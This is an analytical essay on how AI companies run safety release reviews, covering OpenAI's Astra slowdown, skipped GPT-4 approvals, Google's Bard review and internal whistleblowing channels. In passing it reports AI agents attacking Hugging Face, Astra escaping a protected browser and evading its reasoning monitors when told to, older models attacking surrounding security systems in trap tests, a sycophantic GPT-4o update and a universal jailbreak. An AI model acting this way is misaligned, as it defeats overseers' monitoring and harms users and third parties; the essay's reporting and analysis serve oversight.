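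Altman doesn't seem to have answered this point in public. He took the stand the following week, and Musk's lawyers used Murati's testimony to attack Altman's credibility, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). OpenAI argued generally that Musk had sued to damage a competitor of his own AI company, as Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports.

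The jury rejected Musk's suit without having to decide whether Altman had misled Murati, so the verdict neither confirms nor refutes her account. In closing arguments, OpenAI's lawyer focused on whether Musk had attached any conditions to his donations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*.

The review took place because Murati was senior enough to doubt chief executive Sam Altman's word and call the general counsel. A product manager three levels below her would probably have believed Altman or been too nervous to check.

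### The GPT-4 approvals and the test in India

Keach Hagey reported a similar dispute in the Wall Street Journal in 2025. In the winter of 2022, OpenAI's board was considering three additions to GPT-4, and Altman told the directors that the safety board had approved all of them. Helen Toner, then a director, asked for the paperwork and found that the safety board had approved only one.

Microsoft, OpenAI's main partner, also released GPT-4 to users in India through its Bing search engine before the safety board had evaluated it. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety researcher, testified about this at the Musk trial, according to NeuronFeed. Hagey reported that the directors learned of the release when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting at which nobody had mentioned it.

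The India release was one of the warning signs that led the board to briefly fire Altman in 2023, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. OpenAI's lawyers got Campbell to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", the company's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's xAI. That comparison has no bearing on whether Microsoft skipped the review.

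A company's internal review can't bind a partner that already has the model, so the contract has to require the partner to wait for written approval. Anthropic's policy requires the Responsible Scaling Officer to check major contracts, including deployment partnerships, against its safety rules. That check could catch an agreement that lets a partner launch without waiting for approval.

### OpenAI's slowdown over Astra

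In August 2026, OpenAI held back part of its work because of a test result. It described the sequence of events in posts that August and September.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After its agents attacked Hugging Face | Paused research runs that could execute code or use internet tools, and stopped some training of its newest models for two weeks |
| August 7 | Announced that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra; paused work on the model that didn't meet new security requirements |
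| August 18 | Still held back its largest planned training run and many Astra workloads |
| August 28 | Restarted the large training run |
| September 1 | Concluded that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release |
| September 3 | Released GPT-6 Astra, with the most advanced hacking functions limited to a small group of testers |

OpenAI acted on preliminary evidence. Internal tests over a few days had shown a large jump in a model's hacking ability, and experts agreed that it was serious. OpenAI reached its conclusion one evening and published it the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported the same day that the company would test the model more heavily before any release.

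By September 1, OpenAI had much better evidence. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Those flaws might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did well on that too, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In a separate assessment, it broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the host computer.

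The suspicion of August 7 was correct. If OpenAI had waited for proof before tightening its controls, Astra could have run under the old ones for another 25 days.

The credit due to the Preparedness Framework is harder to judge. The two-week training pause followed the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI might well have ordered it without any framework. The framework's clearest contribution was the Critical label, which brought stricter isolation and monitoring for Astra. The August and September posts don't identify who ordered the holds, what the Safety Advisory Group recommended or whether anyone objected. The episode is good evidence that OpenAI can slow down when its leaders agree that it should, but little evidence of what happens when the safety staff want a hold and the chief executive doesn't.

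OpenAI also arguably did less than its framework literally calls for. For a model with Critical hacking ability, the framework calls for the company to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused only the work that fell short of its new requirements. Those requirements could count as the safeguards the framework calls for, but the company was still putting some of them in place while work on Astra continued. On August 18, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI was still promising to revise the framework.

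The release came 27 days after the first announcement, and OpenAI published some unfavorable findings with it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning, which the company's monitors read to catch misbehavior. When testers told Astra to evade those monitors, it sometimes succeeded. Astra also refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's hacking jailbreak tests, up from 59% for its predecessor, but other safeguards still had to catch the remaining 1 in 12 or so.

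There was encouraging evidence too. OpenAI set traps to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. The older model tried to in 56% of these tests, and Astra in none. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings. Reasonable people could disagree about whether this evidence was enough to launch, but they can debate it because OpenAI wrote down the weaknesses along with the strengths.

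### Written exemptions

A secondhand report that "Legal says we don't need a review" shouldn't be enough to skip one. The person granting the exemption should put it in writing, for example:

> I have decided that this update does not need a safety review, because it only translates the menus into Polish. The exemption ends if the team changes the model.

The exemption also has to come from someone with the authority to give it. A lawyer can judge whether the law requires a review, but whoever runs the review decides how the company's own review rules apply. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group now makes the final decision when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. If an executive claimed today that the legal department had exempted a model, the right reply would be that the legal department doesn't decide this. The chief executive can still bypass the group, but then he should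 sign the exemption himself.

This rule takes little staff time. A company that grants 100 exemptions a year and spends 20 minutes on each would use about 33 hours. Delay is a bigger problem, because people become more careful when they have to sign something. A lawyer who would have said "fine" in a corridor may now take two days. A standing written exemption for translations and similar changes would avoid most of those delays.

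### Direct access to the board

OpenAI's directors shouldn't have had to rely on a chance meeting in a hallway. The board's safety committee can demand reports from management, but this only partly solves the problem, because directors can't ask about an issue they have never heard of, and the managers who write the reports may have caused it. The head of the safety team should be able to send an objection straight to the committee and should meet with it regularly without other executives present.

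Directors also need time to act. If the chief executive overrides the safety team on Thursday evening and the model launches on Friday morning, the board has almost no time to use its power to reverse the decision. Two working days between an override and a launch would allow for an emergency call. With three overrides a year, the total delay would be six working days.

The harm to working relationships may be greater. A chief executive may confide less in a safety chief who has a private line to the board, so the safety chief learns about launches later. Directors may also have to settle technical arguments they can't follow. Both problems are smaller if staff use the private line only for written objections to a particular launch or exemption.

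### A recorded reason for every override

An executive who overrides the reviewers should have to write down which recommendation he is rejecting, why, and what would change his mind. For the invented chatbot, the record might read:

> I am launching the update on Friday against the safety team's advice. I think the 15% failure rate comes from unrealistic test conversations. If more than 1 in 200 similar conversations with real users fail in the first week, I will withdraw the update.

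A week later, anyone with access to the monitoring data can check whether he was right. The record also shows that he disagrees with the team about the facts. If he had accepted the 15% figure and launched anyway because of a trade show, the safety team would need to raise a very different concern with him, and probably with the board.

As with any written warning, the obvious cost is legal, and an executive who fears a lawsuit may write something too vague to check.

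The chief executive may also avoid having to override the reviewers by pressuring them until they recommend what he wants. OpenAI's process is vulnerable to this because management appoints the advisory group and the framework tells the group to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". Keeping the reviewers' first draft alongside the final version makes such pressure easier to spot. Without those drafts, an absence of recorded overrides could mean either that the chief executive respects the reviewers' advice or that the reviewers are too timid to oppose him.

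### Waiting when evidence is missing

If an important test is unfinished on launch day and the company has no default rule for who bears the burden of proof, it tends to fall on the safety team. The team then has to prove that the model is dangerous without the test that might have shown it.

Waiting to finish the test is worthwhile when *r* × *H* is greater than *W*, where *H* is the harm if things go badly wrong, *r* is the amount by which finishing the test would reduce the probability of that harm, and *W* is the loss from waiting.

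Suppose a two-week delay for testing costs $50 million, and the feared harm is a cyberattack costing $100 billion. Waiting is worthwhile if the test would reduce the probability of the attack by more than 0.05 percentage points. For a feature that could do at most $10 million of damage, the same delay is never worthwhile, even if the test is certain to prevent the harm. Waiting is therefore a good default for models near a catastrophic threshold, but not for minor app features.

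The main objection is that a reviewer can always think of one more test. OpenAI's rule against filibusters addresses a real problem, because a committee that never finishes its review can block a release without having been given a veto. But letting management proceed without the committee is a drastic remedy. A deadline would solve the problem with less risk. The reviewers would name the missing test and the date they expect a result, and if that date passed without one, the chief executive would have to either wait longer or override them in writing.

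OpenAI uses a much faster version of this for its internal monitoring. When the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, so the burden of proof is on those who want to continue.

This kind of caution has drawbacks. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covers. The company also warned customers that Astra's safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including that of people defending computer systems. While those defenders wait for access, attackers can exploit flaws that Astra could have helped the defenders find.

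A company can respond to missing evidence in less disruptive ways than a hold. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the company's threshold for automating AI research, but said that it was becoming harder to be confident about this. It published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, so as not to rely on that judgment alone. Such a report takes a lot of staff time but needn't delay a launch, and is a reasonable choice when the company is fairly sure that the model is below the threshold. OpenAI couldn't be that confident about Astra in August, and a report would not have contained the model while the company found out.

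## Keeping safety review working under pressure to grow

A company can follow every rule of its release review and still learn little from it. The testers may have had a week for work that needed two months, or the manager who read their findings may have promised the launch to a customer. Both happen more often at a fast-growing company, because it loses more from each week of delay and a competitor always seems close to a launch.

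Six conditions tend to weaken a review in this way. Outsiders rarely see them, but employees can look for the signs.

| Condition | Sign that staff can check |
|---|---|
| Managers set the launch date before testing starts | The plan leaves no days for repairs between the last test result and the launch |
| Reviewers depend on the people who want the launch | The final risk assessment is milder than the first draft, and the authors didn't make the changes |
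| Growth figures outweigh judgment | The launch file contains user ratings but not the testers' objections |
| The team has too few reviewers or too little computing power | Launches per reviewer go up, or promised computing time doesn't arrive |
| Critics leave | Objections per launch fall after a run of resignations |
| Rules loosen when a competitor moves | The company relaxes a requirement shortly before a model would have failed it |

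### Setting the launch date before testing

OpenAI presented its GPT-4o model on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. Verma, Tiku and Zakrzewski (2024) reported in the Washington Post that safety staff had about a week to test the model for catastrophic risks, and that the company sent invitations to the launch party before anyone knew the results. "We basically failed at the process," one employee told them. OpenAI said it "didn't cut corners" but admitted the launch was stressful for its teams. A member of the Preparedness team said the schedule was tight but the team had finished the tests.

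A team can finish its tests and still miss a lot. OpenAI's testers had about six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and one of them told the Financial Times that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months in (Criddle, 2025, *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*). Suppose testers take 30 days on average to find a certain kind of flaw, and are equally likely to find it on any given day. They would then find about 21% of such flaws in a week and about 86% in 60 days.

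A fixed launch date also affects how people read test results. If a test fails on Wednesday and the launch is on Thursday, nobody has time to repair the model. The company must then either cancel a public event or decide that the failure isn't serious, and tired people can sincerely persuade themselves that it isn't.

Longer testing would not have caught everything. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI and allege that it rushed GPT-4o's safety testing to beat Google. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death and says the chatbot urged him to seek help more than 100 times. The Preparedness tests looked for dangers such as help with weapons and hacking, so another month of the same tests would probably have revealed little about the risk to a suicidal teenager. Finding that risk would have required using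 the month to test for other harms.

Outside testers can run out of time too. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for the hacking safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work. A universal jailbreak is a method that gets past a model's safeguards on almost any request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix. But according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the institute couldn't properly check the final configuration, so the strongest independent test was of a version that OpenAI didn't ship.

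A company can avoid much of this by setting a minimum review period instead of a fixed launch date. If a model can't launch until three weeks after the safety team receives the final version, and the engineers deliver it four days late, the launch moves back four days and the testers still get their three weeks. Marketing staff will dislike this because they have to book venues, but they can announce a month instead of a day.

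### Reviewers who depend on the people launching the product

In March 2023 Google was about to release Bard, a chatbot meant to compete with ChatGPT. Two reviewers in its Responsible Innovation group recommended blocking the release because they thought Bard wasn't ready. Jen Gennai, the group's director, took the recommendation out of the document and played down the severity of the risks, according to two people familiar with the process cited by Grant and Weise (2023) in the New York Times article *In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution*.

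Gennai told the newspaper that reviewers weren't supposed to say whether to go ahead, because Bard was an experiment. She said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added more risks to the list. She told Bloomberg that she had passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, and that they had approved a limited launch with stronger safeguards and warnings. Bloomberg's reporters, Alba and Love (2023), found other employees who had tried Bard and disliked it. One called it "a pathological liar", and another thought its scuba diving advice would probably get someone killed or badly hurt.

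Google opened Bard to people on a waiting list on March 21. Nobody seems to have traced a diving accident to it, so the decision to launch may well have been right. The editing is harder to defend because, if the two people's account is accurate, the senior leaders read an assessment without the reviewers' recommendation and may not have known that they were overriding anyone. A director in Gennai's position has to keep the goodwill of executives who want to launch the product, which makes it tempting to soften a document before they see it, especially when the reviewers report to the head of the product.

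The best evidence on whether independence helps comes from banks. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored more than 70 large American bank holding companies on the strength and independence of their risk functions. The score drew on public filings, using measures such as whether the chief risk officer was among the best-paid executives, how that officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how often the board's risk committee met. During the 2007–2009 financial crisis, banks that had scored high beforehand had smaller extreme losses, fewer bad loans and better returns. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was also associated with lower extreme risk in the next.

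Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) found that banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board did better in the financial crisis, in share price and return on equity, than banks whose chief risk officer reported to the chief executive.

By contrast, in another study of banks, *The Hazards of Expert Control*, Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) found that those that appointed a chief risk officer went on to hold more of the new, complicated derivatives that later caused trouble. They suggest that the new officers saw their job partly as raising returns, and that traders watched their own risks less closely once the bank had a chief risk officer.

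These results are consistent with each other if outcomes depend on how much power the risk officer has, not on whether the bank has one. They are all correlations, though, and a cautious bank is more likely to give its risk officer power. A bank can also count its bad loans every quarter, so a good risk officer is eventually proved right, while an AI safety chief who prevents a catastrophe has no similar evidence to show the board. I therefore expect independence to matter at least as much in an AI company, but to be harder to keep.

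### When good numbers outweigh uneasy testers

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter people and agree with them far too readily, a fault known as sycophancy. OpenAI withdrew the update three days later.

OpenAI later said that the update had done well in automated evaluations and in A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone than about sycophancy, and no test measured sycophancy before launch. The company launched the update because users seemed to like it, a decision it later called "the wrong call" (FXStreet, 2025). OpenAI checks hundreds of signals before a release, according to Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, so a vague remark from a few testers could easily get lost.

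But the number of good signals matters much less than whether they could have detected the problem. Suppose 1 update in 10 has a serious personality flaw, and testers say that something feels off with 60% of the flawed updates and 15% of the sound ones. An update that draws this remark then has about a 31% chance of being flawed. A good user rating should lower that chance only if users are less likely to rate flawed updates well, and people often enjoy flattery. If 90% of flattering updates get good ratings, compared with 70% of sound ones, a good rating raises the chance to about 36%. The ratings that OpenAI treated as reassuring may therefore have been a mild warning.

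The company has since promised to block launches over this kind of unease even when the A/B tests look good. The promise is sensible but hard to keep, because a tester has only an impression to set against the product manager's data. It would help to turn that impression into a test. When a tester says that a model seems off, someone could be responsible for writing 50 prompts that would show what is wrong and running them before launch, which might take two days.

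Ethics staff at other technology companies describe the same difficulty. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people whose job was to bring ethics into product development. The interviewees struggled to get attention in companies organized around launches and to express their concerns in numbers when everyone else's goals were numerical. Frequent reorganizations also broke up the relationships they relied on. A study of 25 volunteers can't show how common these problems are, but the interviewees described much of what later went wrong at OpenAI in 2025.

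The need for revenue adds to the pressure. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned in February 2026 over the company's plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT. She warned that OpenAI was creating "strong incentives to override its own rules", according to Tech Brew (2026). OpenAI says that it will label the advertisements and that they won't influence ChatGPT's answers. Employees could check this by asking whether anyone has proposed a change that would raise advertising income but make the answers worse, and who turned it down.

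### Too few reviewers and too little computing power

Safety teams need a lot of computing power to run experiments on large models. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of its computing power to a new Superalignment team, which would research how to control AI systems smarter than people. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that it had been "struggling for compute". Lawfare recounts that OpenAI dissolved the team almost immediately. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later reported that the team had received only about 1% to 2% of the company's computing power, some of it on its oldest hardware.

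The pledge covered only a fifth of the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the team's share of the total would shrink as the company bought more. But even if the total had quadrupled in the ten months before Leike left, a fifth of the original amount would still have been 5% of the new total, and the reported figure is well below that. A safety team relying on such a promise would do better to get it as a number of chips with a delivery date.

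Meta has instead tried to rely less on human reviewers. In May 2025 Allyn and Bond reported for NPR, citing internal documents, that the company planned to automate up to 90% of its reviews of privacy and other risks. A product team would fill in a questionnaire about its change and usually get an instant decision from an AI system, with a list of requirements to meet before launch. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new and complicated ones. The documents showed it was also considering automation for sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

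There is a good case for letting software clear some changes without human review. Ten reviewers handling 1,000 changes a year can spend about 2.2 working days on each. If software safely clears 900 of them, the reviewers have 22 days for each of the remaining 100 and will find things they would miss in two.

But the plan works only if the company keeps its reviewers. In October 2025 Business Insider reported that Meta was cutting jobs in its risk organization because automation had reduced the need for them. If the invented company cuts its team from ten to one, each difficult case gets the same 2.2 days as before, and nobody looks at the other 900.

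The software also relies entirely on the product team's answers to the questionnaire, and a team that hasn't noticed a danger can't report it. Zvika Krieger, who was Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that product managers and engineers mostly aren't privacy experts and that the company doesn't judge them mainly on privacy. A company can check for missed problems with little extra work by sending a random 5% of the automatically cleared changes to human reviewers. If the software clears 900 changes a year, that means 45 extra reviews, and if the reviewers find serious problems in three of them, the software is probably missing about 60 a year.

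### When critics leave

A review can also weaken without any change in the rules, because the people who used to object have left. Suppose 4 of 10 reviewers have doubts about how fast the company is moving. If three of them resign, doubters fall from 40% of the team to 14%, and the next launch may pass with a single objection. An executive could mistake the drop in objections for growing confidence in the product.

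Something like this may have happened at OpenAI in 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that the staff working on the long-term safety of very capable AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. He also described a "chilling effect" on people who wanted to publish research about the risks. He was a critic of the company estimating from outside, and OpenAI didn't respond to Fortune's request for comment. Some of those who left may have had other reasons, such as a better offer.

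People who stay at a company may keep quiet about their concerns. For *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues surveyed 115 people who work in software about their ethical concerns and interviewed 21. Many had recognized a problem but lacked the power to fix it, so training them to spot more problems would do little good. Worries about losing a job or a visa also limited what they were willing to try.

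A company can learn from resignations if someone outside the departing employee's management line conducts the exit interview and asks which launches the employee would have stopped. The board's safety committee is well suited to review the answers. It could also ask for the number of objections per launch before and after each departure.

### David Robinson's account of OpenAI

David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in autumn 2026 after three and a half years, has given the most detailed recent criticism of a safety review by someone who worked in it. He had led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches of new models, according to 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). He explained his resignation in an essay in The Atlantic on October 3.

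Robinson's argument begins with what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, looking for problems and improving the safeguards in response. In passages quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he calls this trial and error and writes that it "guarantees periodic failures", whose scale grows as the systems become more capable. He thinks this was tolerable when a failure meant a rude chatbot, but not when it means a group of agents attacking another company, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face.

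He adds that OpenAI tightened its safeguards after that attack, but that they soon failed again. A monitoring system raised an alarm during a training run but did not stop it, and someone shut the run down by hand two and a half hours later, according to the summary in 新智元's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*. Under OpenAI's rule for alerts about critical security boundaries, staff would have had 30 minutes to show that the alarm was false.

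Robinson blames the pace and a lack of experience rather than his colleagues, whom he describes as smart and hardworking. The pace leaves them little chance to think about large changes, and as far as he knows, he never met a colleague who had helped to keep aircraft flying safely or nuclear reactors from melting down. He wants AI companies to borrow from those industries by having several layers of backup, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. He also wants them to develop a science of making models behave safely when nobody is watching, and to do so before they build much stronger systems. He expects the pressure for these changes to come from outside the companies.

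An OpenAI spokesperson said the company is tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, improving its live monitoring and making sure that its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). Most of this addresses the complaint about safeguards rather than the pace of launches. That week, though, the company also canceled the launch of a new Astra model that had failed its safety tests. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) adds that OpenAI had also stopped training its most advanced models.

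Robinson is a very good witness to how rushed the staff were, because he had to get the safety report for each launch finished. The canceled launch shows that the review still worked, since a bad test result could stop a product. His complaint still holds, because a launch review doesn't address a model's misbehavior during training, and both of his examples happened before release.

Robinson's comparison with nuclear power partly works. A reactor shuts down when certain readings go out of range, without waiting for a person's approval, and a training run could do the same. But engineers understand reactor physics well enough to know which readings matter, and nobody can yet reliably identify the equivalent readings for a large AI model. This is presumably why Robinson asks for a new science as well as more backups.

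### Rules that loosen when a competitor moves

The safety framework is supposed to protect reviewers from pressure by letting them point to a rule the company made when it was calmer, but it protects them less if the company changes that rule.

Anthropic made the best-known change of this kind on February 24, 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy removed the original promise to pause. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that promises binding only one company no longer made sense given the competition, according to AI Coachella Valley's *Anthropic Drops Hard Safety Pledge* (2026). Anthropic also cited slow government action. Besides its Risk Reports, it committed to publish plans for its safety work and to at least match its competitors' safety efforts.

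Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that the company has replaced hard commitments with arguments that seem reasonable to itself. He adds that it hadn't prepared early enough for the next level of safeguards and had already changed some requirements when they became inconvenient. But he credits it with honesty, since openly dropping a promise is better than quietly breaking it or rewriting it just before a release.

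The timing of a policy change can suggest whether launch pressure influenced it. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic adopted version 2.2 of the policy, which narrowed the range of insiders its security standard had to protect against. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model covered by that standard. The change may have been reasonable, because protecting a model from employees who work on it every day is extremely hard. But a reviewer who had planned to object to the launch over insider security could no longer cite the earlier requirement.

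A company's safety promises can weaken if they depend on what its competitors do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly and the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. If several companies have rules like this, one careless release can give all the others a reason to relax their requirements, and each can truthfully say that it is still no worse than the rest. A company can limit this by naming a few safeguards that it will keep whatever its competitors do.

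### Whether a careful company should slow down

Anthropic's argument that a pause by a careful company would let careless ones set the pace deserves a serious answer.

Suppose two companies are equally likely to be first to build a dangerously capable model. The chance of a catastrophe is 1% if the careful company is first and 3% if the careless one is, so the overall risk is 2%. Suppose the careful company can reduce its figure from 1% to 0.8% by delaying for some weeks to improve its safeguards. The delay lowers the overall risk as long as it reduces the company's chance of being first by less than about 4.5 percentage points. The overall risk falls to about 1.92% if the company loses one point, but rises to 2.12% if it loses ten.

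The argument against delay therefore holds when the delay is long, the race is close and the rival is much more careless. It gets weaker as the difference in carefulness shrinks. If the other company's figure is 1.5%, the careful one can give up as much as 14 points and still reduce the overall risk. Executives at each company have an obvious reason to think theirs is much more careful than the others, which can't be true of every company.

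The argument also depends on the rival continuing. When Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down in 2026, Altman backed the plan. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has argued that the world will need powerful AI to defend itself against rogue agents, but that this "must not" become "an excuse for recklessness" (quoted in Willison, 2026). These statements require little of the companies, but they make it harder for either one to claim that the other would exploit a pause.

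Anthropic has since put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027, to improve its security and alignment. Amodei announced the delay on November 30, 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and said that no incident had prompted it. Smaller experiments continue. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, and it will wait 14 days before using each new model for research on making AI more capable.

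Forecasters at the AI Futures Project (2026) estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about 5% to 7% of the delay. One would expect a small effect when the company's other research continues and its competitors keep training.

The delay therefore gives the world very little extra time. It could still be worthwhile, because six weeks of security work would make Anthropic's own next model safer whatever other companies do. The estimate also weakens the usual objection that delay gives careless rivals a lead. If six weeks barely changes when dangerous models arrive, it probably doesn't give those rivals much of a lead either.

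### Whether overrides are usually right

Executives who overrule their reviewers often turn out to be right. Most risky launches don't end in disaster, and reviewers who are blamed for accidents but get no credit for successful products have a reason to object too often.

Suppose reviewers object to 20 launches in a year, and 2 of those would do serious harm. An executive who overrides every objection is right 18 times. The first five overrides have about a 55% chance of all going well, and by then the executive may have decided that the reviewers worry too much.

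Whether that executive has a good policy depends on the stakes. If holding a launch costs $1 million and each harmful launch costs $50 million, overriding all 20 objections leads to two harmful launches and costs $100 million, while accepting all of them costs $20 million. If each harmful launch costs only $5 million, overriding them all costs $10 million and is better. So either a sensible executive or a reckless one could have a 90% override record, and Bard's uneventful release is weak evidence of whether Google was right to discount its reviewers.

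Reviewers can make their objections harder to dismiss by matching the strength of each one to the risk. If they give 18 of 20 launches a 3% chance of serious harm and the other two a 60% chance, an executive can accept the strong objections and override the weak ones. After a year or two, both sides can compare the estimates with what happened. If a team rates every launch red, the executive has to guess which ones are most dangerous, usually under pressure to meet a launch date.

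## Reporting a concern through the company's own channel

Staff who see a release review go wrong, and whose manager won't act, can usually report it through a formal internal channel that bypasses the manager and often allows anonymous reports. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published policies for their channels. OpenAI gives some people who report concerns a date by which they will hear back, while Anthropic promises to tell its board about every report.

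In an invented case, a tester learns that a model went on sale last week without a hacking test that the company's safety framework requires. The release record marks the test as complete, but she can't find any results. Her manager says the previous model passed and the new one is nearly the same. Someone may have ticked the wrong box or falsified the record to keep the launch date. She decides to report it.

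### Two routes at OpenAI

In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) adopted a new version of its Raising Concerns Policy, which separates misconduct from AI safety concerns. The skipped test could be either. Intentional violations of the company's policies on testing AI are misconduct, but the listed examples of AI safety concerns include "Noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework" and gaps in launch processes. The right label therefore depends mostly on whether somebody skipped the test on purpose, which the tester can't know before an investigation.

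| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| First reply | OpenAI aims for 2 business days | No deadline |
| Who handles it | An investigation team, after a check for conflicts of interest | The compliance team, with subject experts |
| Question they try to answer | Did anyone break the law or a company policy? | Did the right people decide, with enough information? |
| Method | Documents and interviews | A review that OpenAI does not consider a formal investigation |
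| Who else may hear of it | HR, a manager, sometimes the board's Audit Committee | Senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee |
| What the reporter hears | An update within 30 days, barring unusual circumstances | That the review has ended |

Suppose a vice president knew that the test was missing and accepted the risk. A misconduct investigator would interview whoever filled in the release record and might find that it was falsified. If the report were handled as a safety concern instead, the compliance team could conclude that the vice president had enough authority and information to decide, and close the case without asking about the record.

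The misconduct route has a different weakness, because it can end with a reprimand while the untested model stays on sale. Only the description of the safety route mentions the Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee, which are better placed to do something about the model. The tester should therefore ask for both:

> The release record for last week's launch marks the hacking test as complete, but the test system shows no runs on this model. I am reporting this as a possible intentional policy violation and as an AI safety concern. Please find out who completed the record, and immediately tell the Safety Advisory Group that the model is on sale without this test. I would like to know by Friday how you are handling each part.

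She may also have a legal argument for using the misconduct route. OpenAI's definition of misconduct includes any violation of a law on AI testing, intentional or not. If OpenAI promised the test in its SB 53 framework, skipping it would violate SB 53 and therefore count as misconduct.

A separate route for safety concerns makes sense because many of them are honest disagreements about how much testing is enough, and colleagues would soon resent an investigator who questioned them about each one. The route also improves on the policy that OpenAI (2024) used before, which referred concerns about launches to the teams responsible for them. Under that policy, the tester's report would probably have gone back to the people who launched the model.

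The lack of a deadline is harder to defend. An inquiry into a padded expense claim can usually wait a month, but a missing hacking test matters most in the first days after launch, when nobody yet knows what attackers can do with the model.

The tester can report anonymously through the Integrity Line, which OpenAI introduced in April 2024, according to OpenAI's announcement of the new policy (2026). The compliance team can send her questions through the line without learning who she is, and OpenAI says it can't access the metadata that would identify her. Anonymous reporting won't protect her much if only three people could have noticed the missing results. She can reduce the risk by citing records that many colleagues can open and leaving out anything she heard in a small meeting. She also needs to check the line for questions, because OpenAI may drop a report that is too vague to investigate.

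### Anthropic's route

Anthropic published its policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in December 2025. It revised the reporting policy internally in February 2026 and posted the new version in March. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people inside AI companies, pointed out in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) that the reporting policy covers only the RSP. Anthropic said it had other policies for other kinds of misconduct, but it had not published them.

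The tester therefore has to work out whether the RSP required the test. That became harder when version 3.0 replaced fixed lists of controls with arguments about overall risk. The RSP also describes the goals in the company's safety roadmap as "not hard commitments", so missing one probably isn't a breach. Her case would be much stronger if a published Risk Report had relied on a test that nobody ran.

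If she goes ahead, she can report anonymously on a platform run by an outside company, NAVEX. The report goes by default to the Responsible Scaling Officer, but she can choose another recipient, and Anthropic promises that at least one of the choices will be an executive who doesn't report to that officer. The company says it will investigate promptly, correct any breach it confirms and document its findings. The board gets quarterly updates on all reports, including unfounded ones, and hears promptly about any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk. The RSP sets no deadline for responding to the tester.

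The February revision also lets staff ask informally about possible violations, according to Anthropic's log of policy updates. This helps someone who isn't sure what the RSP requires, but an informal conversation doesn't count as a report. If the tester mentions the missing results to the officer over lunch and the officer calls it a clerical error, the board may never hear about it. If that answer doesn't satisfy her, she needs to file a formal report, even if it is only two sentences long.

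### When the recipient made the decision

The Responsible Scaling Officer receives these reports by default and also approves release decisions. If the officer let a model launch without a test, a tester's complaint about that decision would go to the same officer.

Under Anthropic's policy, at least one board member receives any report about the officer's own conduct. In the policy's first version, such reports went to the company's president. But the tester doesn't know who agreed to skip the test, so she may blame a product manager and unknowingly send her report to the officer who approved the decision.

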